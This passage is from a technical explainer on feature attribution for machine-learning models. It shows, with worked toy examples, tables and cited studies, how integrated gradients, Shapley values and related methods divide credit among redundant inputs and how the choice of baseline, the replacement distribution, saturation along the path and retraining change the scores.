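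Ancona and colleagues found that in a shallow network trained to classify the sentiment of IMDB reviews, each word contributed almost independently of its context, and gradient × input, integrated gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT and leave-one-out were all equivalent. An OR of "great" and "loved it" would be a poor model of that network, because in an OR the second phrase adds nothing once the first is present.

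The toy functions here only add, clip and take maxima, whereas recurrent networks with gates also multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule loses completeness under such multiplication and diverges from integrated gradients, so the two methods' agreement on the capped sum does not extend to those networks.

Four evaluations of the capped sum are enough to establish that its two inputs are redundant. Checking every combination of ten phrases takes 1,024 evaluations, and 50 phrases take about $10^{15}$. So for most trained networks, nobody has a complete list of redundant inputs to check the attribution scores against.

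## How the baseline changes the credit

The baseline determines which difference in output the scores account for. If the baseline is a review with neither phrase, and so no praise, the scores account for the film review's higher output. If the baseline is a review that already contains "loved it", the two outputs are equal, so there is no difference to account for.

For the capped sum $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, the scores depend on the baseline. With baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input 0.5. With baseline $(0,1)$, the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so completeness requires the scores to sum to 0. Both methods also satisfy what Sarpong and Commey call missingness, which means that an input equal to its baseline value scores 0. The score for $x_2$ is therefore 0, so the score for $x_1$ must also be 0.

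A baseline can also contain part of the evidence. From $(0.5, 0)$ the output has only 0.5 left to rise. The straight path is $(0.5 + 0.5\alpha,\; \alpha)$, and the sum of the inputs reaches the cap at $\alpha = 1/3$. Integrated gradients therefore give

$$a_1 = 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.17, \qquad a_2 = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.33$$

For the Shapley value, whichever input is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each scores 0.25. Integrated gradients give more credit to $x_2$ only because its baseline is further from its final value.

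The table adds two baselines that occur in practice. The point $(0.5, 0.5)$ is the average input if each phrase appears in half of all reviews. The point $(-1, -1)$ represents replacing praise with criticism, where −1 codes a negative phrase.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
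| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $(0.5, 0)$ | 0.5 | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 |
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | −2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The average input gives each phrase a score of 0 because two half-present phrases already reach the cap, although no real review contains half a phrase. With the critical baseline, replacing "great" with "terrible" cancels "loved it" and brings the output to 0, so leave-one-out gives each phrase a score of 1, as if both were necessary.

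### Baselines drawn from data

An analyst can also average the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. Suppose each phrase appears in half of all reviews, independently of the other. A quarter of the baselines then contain neither phrase, and with these each phrase scores 0.5. The other three quarters contain at least one phrase, and with these both phrases score zero. The average is 0.125 for each phrase under both integrated gradients and Shapley values.

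With $n$ redundant phrases that each appear independently with probability $p$, the score of each is

$$a_i = \frac{(1 - p)^n}{n}$$

For ten phrases that each appear in a fifth of reviews, each phrase scores about 0.011, compared with 0.1 from an all-zero baseline. The model and the review are the same. The scores fall because most reviews already contain some praise, so another positive review is less surprising.

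Real features are rarely independent, so the analyst also has to choose how to replace the removed ones. Interventional (or marginal) replacement ignores the features that are kept, while conditional replacement takes them into account.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the simplest case. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. In the data $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$, and both equal 1 half the time. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest are replaced. At $(1,1)$:

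| Features kept | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two replacement methods differ only in the row for $x_2$. When $x_2 = 1$ is known, marginal replacement still draws $x_1$ as 0 or 1 with equal probability, while conditional replacement sets $x_1$ to 1 because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$. The Shapley values are therefore $(0.5, 0)$ under marginal replacement and $(0.25, 0.25)$ under conditional replacement.

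The conditional column has the pattern of an OR, with a low value for the empty set and the same high value for every other set. If the model computed the OR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, both kinds of replacement would give $(0.25, 0.25)$ on these data. Conditional scores therefore can't distinguish a model that uses one column from a model for which the two columns are redundant. Marginal scores can, but only because computing them involves running the model on $(0,1)$, which never occurs in the data and is the only input where the two models differ.

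*RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model $\alpha x_1 + \beta x_2$ in which a known rule determines $x_2$ from $x_1$, but no known rule determines $x_1$ from $x_2$. Building the known rule into the Shapley calculation moves exactly half of the marginal score of $x_2$ to $x_1$.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued about marginal and conditional replacement since at least 2019. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the dispute its usual name in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the process that generated the data.

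The best argument for marginal replacement is causal. Janzing and colleagues distinguish real features from the numbers fed into the program. Changing one of those numbers leaves the others unchanged, even if the real features tend to change together. The effect of setting an input is therefore the average output with that input fixed and the others drawn from their usual joint distribution, which is marginal replacement. This holds whatever the causal relations among the real features. On this view, giving a credit of 0.25 to an input that the program never reads is an error.

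*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues against marginal replacement because it runs the model on implausible combinations of features absent from its training data, where its output has little practical relevance. In the copy example, training did not favor any particular output at $(0,1)$. Whether the model computes $x_1$ or the OR may depend on its random starting weights, and an explanation that changes with those weights may reveal little about the task.

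The choice of baseline depends partly on whether anyone will submit inputs with unrealistic combinations of values. A loan applicant, or someone trying to manipulate the model's output, can change one entry on a form without changing the others. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug response doesn't need to know how the model behaves on patients who could not exist.

Chen and colleagues tested both situations. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their means, in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test favours marginal values almost by construction, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is the change in output when that feature is replaced with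 its mean.

In the gene experiment, they used real expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by average score. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. When they fitted an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, marginal scores reflected the correlations better. Someone who wants redundant genes to share credit can therefore change the model instead of the attribution method.

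In a third example, a model predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional Shapley values still gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. This would mislead someone who wanted to know which variables the model uses, but it could help someone check whether a model relies indirectly on a characteristic that its developers left out, such as race.

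Conditional values also have a practical problem, because the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every value in a table is unique and the analyst averages the model's output over the rows that match the kept features. Any single feature then identifies the row, so $v(S)$ equals the full output for every set except the empty one. As with an OR, each of the $n$ features receives $1/n$ of the credit, including any that the model ignores.

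The dispute is not settled. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and does not consider the marginal one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, default to marginal replacement. Two analysts could therefore report different "Shapley values" for the copy example, one $(0.5, 0)$ and the other $(0.25, 0.25)$.

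### Baselines for images and tables

A black baseline is common for images. Integrated gradients multiply by $x_i - x'_i$, so with this baseline a black pixel scores 0 even if it belongs to a black object that the classifier recognises. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a medical example of the same problem in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of 0 it would receive no credit for a prediction of high risk.

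They compared several alternatives on Inception V4, an image classifier with 1,000 possible classes:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel as far as possible from its actual value. It has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original image.
- A blurred copy removes fine detail and so favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. If the classifier can still recognise the object, the baseline contains redundant evidence.
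- Random noise can come from a uniform distribution or from a Gaussian centred on the image.
- Training images serve as baselines in a method called expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many of them.

Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scored pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how far the output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the pixels were also removed by blurring, which suggests that a baseline scores better on this test when it resembles the values that replace the removed pixels. They did not name a best baseline.

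In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features. They used integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values. They replaced the top-ranked features with noise and measured how much classification performance fell. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines generally did well, but uniform-noise and maximum-distance baselines often did little better than a random baseline, if at all.

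Uniform noise was thus among the better baselines for images but among the worse ones for tables. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform draws may produce unrealistic rows. Both studies are several years old and used small or now dated models, so their rankings are weak guides for current systems. Even so, their disagreement means that a baseline that works on one kind of data may fail on another.

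Training examples used as baselines can also contain the evidence under study, and how often they do depends on the task. With 1,000 equally common image classes, a random training image has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing the same class as the image under study, so averaging over training data could leave the credit for redundant evidence nearly intact. For a sentiment classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, half of the baselines have the same sentiment as the review under study, so averaging could cut that credit roughly in half.

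More recent work still treats the choice of baseline as open. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations, and that most remedies average over several baselines or build a set of them. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which question is being asked, but warns that an average state may never occur, which is common when there are many variables. The half-present phrases in the capped sum are a small example of such a state.

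### Baselines for text and language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Deleting a word shortens the text and shifts every later word, and what remains may be ungrammatical. Substituting another word keeps the length but adds the new word's meaning.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) shows how large that effect can be. A version of the language model BERT, fine-tuned for sentiment, classifies the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To score "plot", the Shapley calculation compares texts that contain the word with texts that have a substitute in its place. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, and "practice is fun but brief" a probability of 0.51. In that comparison, "plot" seems to be strong evidence for a positive review, mainly because "practice" pushes the model toward a negative classification.

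Both random and context-appropriate substitutes identified "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but they often misranked "plot" and "but". To fix this, Lu prefers substitutes that are uninformative about the label, meaning that the model's prediction given the substitute equals its average prediction. This requirement is useful when evidence is redundant. A language model's likely substitute for "great" may well be "excellent", and the output would then stay the same because the baseline restored the evidence.

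Some language models have a natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the integrated gradients baseline for a diffusion model, which learns to treat the mask as missing information because it is trained to fill in masked words at any position. The paper contrasts this with autoregressive models, which predict one word after another and never learn to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information.

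Even the mask token has two problems as a baseline. The model is trained on masks and real words, but not on the mixtures of the two that lie along the integrated-gradients path. A model trained to fill in gaps may also infer a masked "great" from a nearby "loved it", in which case masking one phrase at a time would behave partly like conditional replacement.

For autoregressive models, the path from the baseline to the input can distort the scores. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a language model, using all-zero word vectors as the baseline. Early words received disproportionately high scores, which obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". The gradients were large near the baseline, where the inputs were unlike anything in training, so that part of the path dominated the total. The paper concludes that the method performs poorly for large language models, but this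 evidence concerns a zero baseline and may not apply to others.

A baseline inside the network can give no credit to an input that matches it, just as a black image gives none to black pixels. *LIG* (2026) attributes the output of a transformer's attention layer, which combines information from different words, to the words that feed it. One of its baselines replaces every word's vector with the vector of the word being studied. That word then equals its own baseline and always scores 0. The method therefore has to estimate the word's contribution separately, using the scores from a zero baseline.

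### The saturated part of the path

In the capped sum, only the part of the integrated-gradients path where the output rises contributes to the scores. Trained image networks behave differently.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path where the output had completed 90% of its rise. They used 2,500 ImageNet images, a zero baseline and 200 steps. The table compares the summed absolute scores from the two parts.

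| Network | Share of the path before the split | Size of later scores relative to earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.8 |

By completeness, the scores from the later part of the path sum to only 10% of the change in output. Individual scores can still be large because positive and negative scores cancel. In Inception-v3, the full attribution had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the scores from the later part and 0.63 with those from the earlier part, so it mostly reflected the part of the path where the output hardly changed.

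"Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients" proposed using only the gradients from the earlier part of the path from the baseline to the input, before the model's output levels off. On a removal test where higher is better, this raised the score for Inception-v3 from 0.249 to 0.284, with smaller gains for the other two networks tested. Adding small amounts of noise to the image also changed these attributions less than it changed those from the full path.

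Other variants change the path or its weights. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path that reveals the least important pixels first. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point, so stretches where the output is flat contribute nothing. In the paper's ImageNet tests, this method beat standard integrated gradients, the truncated version and Guided Integrated Gradients.

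On the capped sum with a zero baseline, truncating the path at 90% gives each input 0.45 instead of 0.5. The reweighted version changes the scores much more. The slope for each input is 1 and the output rises at a rate of 2 until $\alpha = 0.5$:

$$a_1 = \int_0^{0.5} 1 \times 2 \, d\alpha = 1$$

Each input gets full credit, so the scores sum to 2 although the output rises by only 1. Walker and colleagues say that their method keeps the completeness property of integrated gradients when the function never decreases along the path, but completeness fails here even though the function never decreases. With $n$ equal redundant inputs, each still scores 1, because the output rises $n$ times as fast over $1/n$ of the path.

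Neither variant helps when one redundant input takes effect earlier on the path than another. Consider

$$y = \min\big(1,\; 4x_1 + \max(0,\; 4x_2 - 3)\big)$$

at $(1,1)$, again from $(0,0)$. Each input is sufficient alone. Along the straight path, $x_1$ brings the output to 1 at $\alpha = 0.25$, and $x_2$ has no effect until $\alpha = 0.75$. Integrated gradients give $(1, 0)$, the truncated version gives $(0.9, 0)$ and the reweighted version gives $(4, 0)$, whereas the Shapley value is 0.5 for each. Here the missing credit comes from the order in which the inputs take effect, and removing noise from the flat stretch can't restore it.

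### Hidden baselines

Some methods have an implicit baseline. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out that a gradient method is integrated gradients with a single step and an all-zero baseline. With the factor $x_i - x'_i$ included, the result is gradient × input.

The meaning of a zero input depends on how the data was prepared. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a phrase is present and 0 when it is absent. If the input $x$ is 1 for presence and 0 for absence, the model computes $x$, and gradient × input gives a phrase that is present a score of 1. If the input $z$ uses the reverse encoding, the model computes $1 - z$, and the same phrase scores $0 \times (-1) = 0$. Many pipelines also subtract the mean from each feature, which makes zero represent the average input. If each phrase in the capped sum appears in half of the reviews, the average input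 already produces the full output.

The LRP rules that split relevance in proportion to $x_i w_{ij}$ also have an implicit baseline of zero, because an input of zero receives no relevance. They use the same baseline for hidden units, even one that is active when every input is absent. This is why they gave both inputs zero credit in the one-ReLU network and DeepLIFT did not.

Attribution needs a baseline even when none is stated. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, a model that always outputs 1 uses none of its inputs, so each should score 0, but completeness without a baseline would require the scores to sum to 1.

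### Choosing and reporting a baseline

Before computing any scores, an analyst should run the model on the baseline. If the output is close to the output on the real input, the baseline probably contains some of the redundant evidence, and the analyst can learn little about the inputs from low scores. For baselines drawn from data, it is useful to measure what share already produce the output. In the example with independent phrases, three quarters did.

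An unusually low output at the baseline is also a warning sign, because the baseline may contain evidence for the opposite answer. From $(-1, -1)$, restoring one input of the capped sum raises the output only to 0, so neither phrase looks sufficient on its own. With a neutral baseline, restoring any one of the redundant inputs should be enough to restore the output. Checking this takes one extra run of the model per input.

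Analysts should also check what input a value of zero represents after preprocessing, and say whether replacement values were drawn from a marginal or conditional distribution. If several baselines are reasonable, they should report the scores for each before averaging them. For example, if "great" scores 0.5 against an empty review and 0 against a review that already says "loved it", the difference shows that the phrases are redundant, which an average of 0.25 would hide.

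## What proofs establish about sharing credit

Attribution methods divide the credit for redundant inputs differently, even with the same model and baseline. Some researchers have tried to settle how it should be divided. They state axioms, which are properties that any good attribution should have, and prove which methods satisfy them.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss five axioms that recur throughout the literature:

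- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero.
- **Completeness:** the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- **Symmetry:** two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes $f$ and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.
- **Null input:** a feature that $f$ does not depend on scores zero.
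- **Linearity:** the scores for $af + bg$ are $a$ times the scores for $f$ plus $b$ times the scores for $g$.

Completeness implies sensitivity if features that keep their baseline value score zero, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the whole change in output. Sensitivity alone doesn't determine how to divide credit between the two phrases in the film review, because both differ from the baseline.

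| Method | Sensitivity | Completeness | Symmetry | Null input | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear fit to evenly random removals | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, fixed baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
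| LRP, positive-only | no | no | no | no | no |

Epsilon-LRP belongs in the first row for ReLU networks, where it is equivalent to gradient × input. The linear fit is the method that gave ten redundant phrases 0.002 each. Its coefficients are known in game theory as Banzhaf values, which weight every combination of features equally. The Shapley row assumes a fixed baseline because conditional replacement can give credit to a column the model does not use.

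The result in the integrated gradients row relies on the gradient existing along the path. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the whole straight path lies on the kink where $x_1 = x_2$, so the scores depend on which gradient the software uses there.

DeepLIFT fails the null-input and symmetry axioms because its scores depend on how a network is built, not only on the function it computes. The networks $f$ and $g$ from the earlier example compute the same function, so $f - g$ is zero everywhere and depends on neither input. At $(3,1)$, DeepLIFT still gives it the scores $(1.5, -0.5) - (2, -1) = (-0.5, 0.5)$, which breaks the null-input axiom. If both networks first multiply $x_2$ by ⅓, the same scores appear at $(3,3)$, where symmetry requires equal scores because the zero function is symmetric. Sarpong and Commey's table lists DeepLIFT as satisfying both axioms. It also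 leaves symmetry blank for gradient × input, although a symmetric function has equal slopes at equal inputs, so the method scores those inputs equally.

The positive-only rule can fail all five. For instance, $x_2$ cancels out of $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) - \max(0, x_2)$, but at $(1,1)$ the rule still gives it half the credit.

### Why the axioms leave a choice

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy all five axioms, but for the capped sum at $(3,1)$, integrated gradients give $(0.75, 0.25)$ and Shapley values give $(0.5, 0.5)$. This difference may seem to contradict Lloyd Shapley's 1953 proof that only one way of dividing a payoff satisfies completeness, symmetry, the null-input axiom and linearity.

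His proof breaks any payoff into simple pieces. Let $u_T$ be 1 when every feature in the set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The OR is then

$$\text{OR} = u_{\{1\}} + u_{\{2\}} - u_{\{1,2\}}$$

The first piece does not depend on $x_2$, so the null-input axiom and completeness give it scores of $(1, 0)$. The second piece gets $(0, 1)$ for the same reason. In the third, the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give $(0.5, 0.5)$. By linearity, the scores for the OR are $(1,0) + (0,1) - (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)$.

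The theorem covers only scores that depend on the outputs with each feature fully present or fully absent. Its symmetry axiom is also stronger than the one listed above, because it applies even when interchangeable inputs have different values. At $(3,1)$ each input produces the full output alone, so Shapley's axiom requires them to get the same score. Anyone who thinks an input of 3 deserves more credit than an input of 1 has to reject that axiom.

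Sundararajan and colleagues cite a related theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which shows that the only methods satisfying completeness, linearity, the null-input axiom and implementation invariance are those that integrate the gradient along a path from baseline to input, or average such integrals over several paths. Integrating along the path that raises $x_1$ before $x_2$ therefore satisfies all four axioms, even though it gives $x_1$ all the credit for the OR. If symmetry is also required, the straight path is the only single path that qualifies. However, averaging over all $n!$ paths that switch on one feature at a time is also symmetric, and gives the Shapley value.

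Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any sufficiently well-behaved method satisfying completeness, linearity and the null-input axiom must give scores close to the slope multiplied by the distance from the baseline, with a gap at most proportional to the maximum curvature of $f$. For a linear model the gap is zero, so all such methods agree. The capped sum has a sharp corner where the curvature is unbounded, so the theorem does not limit the gap there, which is why integrated gradients can give 0.5 at a point where the slope is 0.

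One approach keeps linearity as its only axiom and builds scores up from very simple functions. In its two-dimensional example, the score of $x_1$ is the average output when $x_1$ keeps its value and $x_2$ varies uniformly from 0 to 1. For the capped sum at $(1,1)$, this average is 1 for both inputs, so each redundant input gets full credit. The formula violates the null-input axiom, because for the model $f = x_1$ it gives the unused $x_2$ a score of 0.5.

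### Completeness conflicts with single removal

No attribution method can satisfy completeness and symmetry on the OR of two inputs while also making each score equal the change in output when that input alone is removed. For the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, completeness requires $a_1 + a_2 = 1$ and symmetry requires $a_1 = a_2$, so both scores must be 0.5. But removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so the removal requirement makes both scores 0.

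When either of two redundant inputs is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, completeness requires their attributions to sum to 1. Single removal requires each attribution to equal the change in output when only that input is removed, which is 0. These two requirements therefore conflict even without symmetry. With $n$ redundant inputs, completeness and symmetry together give each input $1/n$, while single removal still gives each 0. The requirements are compatible when the inputs contribute independently, as in a linear model.

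The reverse problem is just as serious for someone trying to understand a model. Completeness and symmetry force the same scores on functions that behave very differently:

| Function at $(1,1)$ | Complete, symmetric scores | Drop when one input is removed | Output with one input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two inputs | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

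The word "great" can therefore score 0.5 whether deleting the phrase would have no effect or would reverse the classification.

The methods thus disagree partly because they measure different things. The second column shows how to divide the rise from 0 to 1 between two contributors. The third shows whether deleting "great" would change the classification, and the fourth shows whether "great" alone would have been enough. Choosing what to measure doesn't always determine the result, since integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the rise between contributors and still differ at $(3,1)$.

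*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that additive scores cannot model some very simple functions, even with only one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can. For the OR of two phrases, scores of $(0.5, 0.5)$ predict an output of 0.5 when only one phrase is present, but the true output is 1. A single score of 1 for the pair avoids this error, but the analyst first has to know which inputs belong together.

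### Minimal sufficient sets

Another line of work uses logic instead of dividing a total. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define an abductive explanation, or minimal sufficient set, as a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A prediction can have several such sets, and they may differ in size. A feature is called relevant if it belongs to at least one of them and necessary if it belongs to all of them.

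In the film review, "great" and "loved it" each form a minimal sufficient set, so both phrases are relevant and neither is necessary. This describes the redundancy without splitting credit between them. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing their values can change the prediction, and the only one here contains both phrases. Every minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation.

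This definition needs no baseline, but it depends on which values the other features could take. If a phrase can also be critical, as with the baseline $(-1, -1)$, neither phrase alone guarantees a positive review. The only minimal sufficient set then contains both phrases, and each becomes necessary.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values mislead people because they can misrank relevant and irrelevant features. One of their examples has two inputs and three classes, numbered 0, 3 and 4:

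| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

At $(1,1)$ the class is 3, and $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees it, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. They compute Shapley values by averaging the class number over all values of the missing inputs. The average is 2.5 with neither input known, 3 with $x_1$ known, 3.5 with $x_2$ known and 3 with both. This gives

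$$a_1 = \frac{(3 - 2.5) + (3 - 3.5)}{2} = 0, \qquad a_2 = \frac{(3.5 - 2.5) + (3 - 3)}{2} = 0.5$$

The input that determines the class scores zero, and the one that makes no difference gets all the credit.

This example depends on treating class labels as quantities. If the output is instead 1 for class 3 and 0 otherwise, the scores become $(0.5, 0)$, as they should. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones even in functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) adds that such problems occur rather frequently in classifiers of this kind.

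Huang and Marques-Silva themselves raise a better objection, that the two approaches measure different things. Suppose a model outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ or $x_2 = 0$. At $(1,1)$, $x_1$ guarantees the output and $x_2$ is irrelevant, yet the Shapley value of $x_2$, averaging over all inputs, is −0.125. The score is negative because learning only that $x_2 = 1$ lowers the average output from 0.75 to 0.5. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that an irrelevant feature should still have no importance. To support this, they prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in some minimal adversarial example, meaning a smallest set of changes that alters the prediction.

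Their argument is persuasive for users who want to know what would keep or change a decision, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong about average outputs. The OR also isn't one of the troublesome cases. Averaging over all inputs gives both phrases a Shapley value of 0.125, so both count as important under either approach. Leave-one-out, by contrast, scores both as zero even though they are relevant.

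One can also build importance scores from the minimal sufficient sets. A simple method gives each set an equal share of the credit and divides that share equally among its members. Each phrase in the OR then scores 0.5, and irrelevant features always score zero. Another method computes Shapley values for a game whose value is 1 whenever the features present include a minimal sufficient set.

These two scores can differ too. Suppose a review is positive if it contains "great", or if it contains both "not" and "bad", and all three words are present. The minimal sufficient sets are {"great"} and {"not", "bad"}. Equal sharing gives 0.5 to "great" and 0.25 to each of the other words, while the Shapley version gives ⅔ to "great" and ⅙ to each of the others. Computation is also a problem because there can be many minimal sufficient sets. A prediction that needs one phrase from each of 20 redundant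 pairs has $2^{20}$ of them, or about a million.

### What complete scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about what a user can infer from scores. The user sees only the scores and must decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Each decision rule is judged by its worst performance over all the models that fit each behaviour. If the scores come from a complete and linear method, no rule can in general do better than random guessing.

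If a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2, completeness fixes that input's score at $f(2) - f(0)$, regardless of the outputs in between. In one such model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1. In another, it rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. The input gets a score of 1 in both models, although increasing it further would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The gradient at the input captures this difference.

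Linearity extends this to models with many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues use a weaker form of linearity than the one above. It requires only that each input in a sum of one-input functions gets the score of its own function. They also assume that the feature can vary continuously around its value, that the baseline extends outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model class can represent enough piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models do not.

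Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear, and the theorem shows how little anyone can infer from such scores. Two papers overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a particular score may still be informative about a particular model. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also report average-case failures for a family of polynomial models and on eight standard datasets.

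These mistakes matter in practice. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival benefit. A zero score does not generally support that conclusion, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

With a single baseline, the theorem does not cover removing an input, because the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood. Comparing OR, average and AND covers removal for redundant inputs, because the three functions receive the same scores but respond differently when an input is removed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

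### Rankings that change with retraining

All the results so far concern one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues ask what happens to a ranking of features when someone trains the model again. They consider collinear features, meaning features that are correlated with one another, and rank them by overall importance, such as the average absolute Shapley value across a dataset. They consider three properties:

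- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model gives the first a higher score.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is **complete** if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

This last property has nothing to do with completeness in the earlier sense, where scores sum to the change in output.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two features. To prove this, suppose one trained model gives feature $j$ the higher score and another gives it to feature $k$. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second model, which scores $k$ higher.

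The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They argue that this property holds whenever two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping the features in any trained model then produces another model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. Training must also involve some randomness. When they turned off random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees in sequence, all 50 retrained models gave the same ranking.

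If two columns are exact copies, training might produce a model that uses only the first column, one that uses only the second, or one that computes their OR. For each of the first two models, a faithful ranking puts the column the model uses higher, so their rankings are opposite. In the OR model, the columns get equal scores, so either order is faithful.

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if the order of at least one correlated pair of features reversed more than 10% of the time. By that standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. This does not mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable, because a single unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The criterion may explain part of that difference,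 since a dataset with more pairs has more chances to contain an unstable one.

The experiments changed the split between training and test data along with the random seed, so some reversals came from scoring the models on different examples. In a breast cancer dataset, 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable. When the test set was fixed, the number fell to 102, so most of the instability remained.

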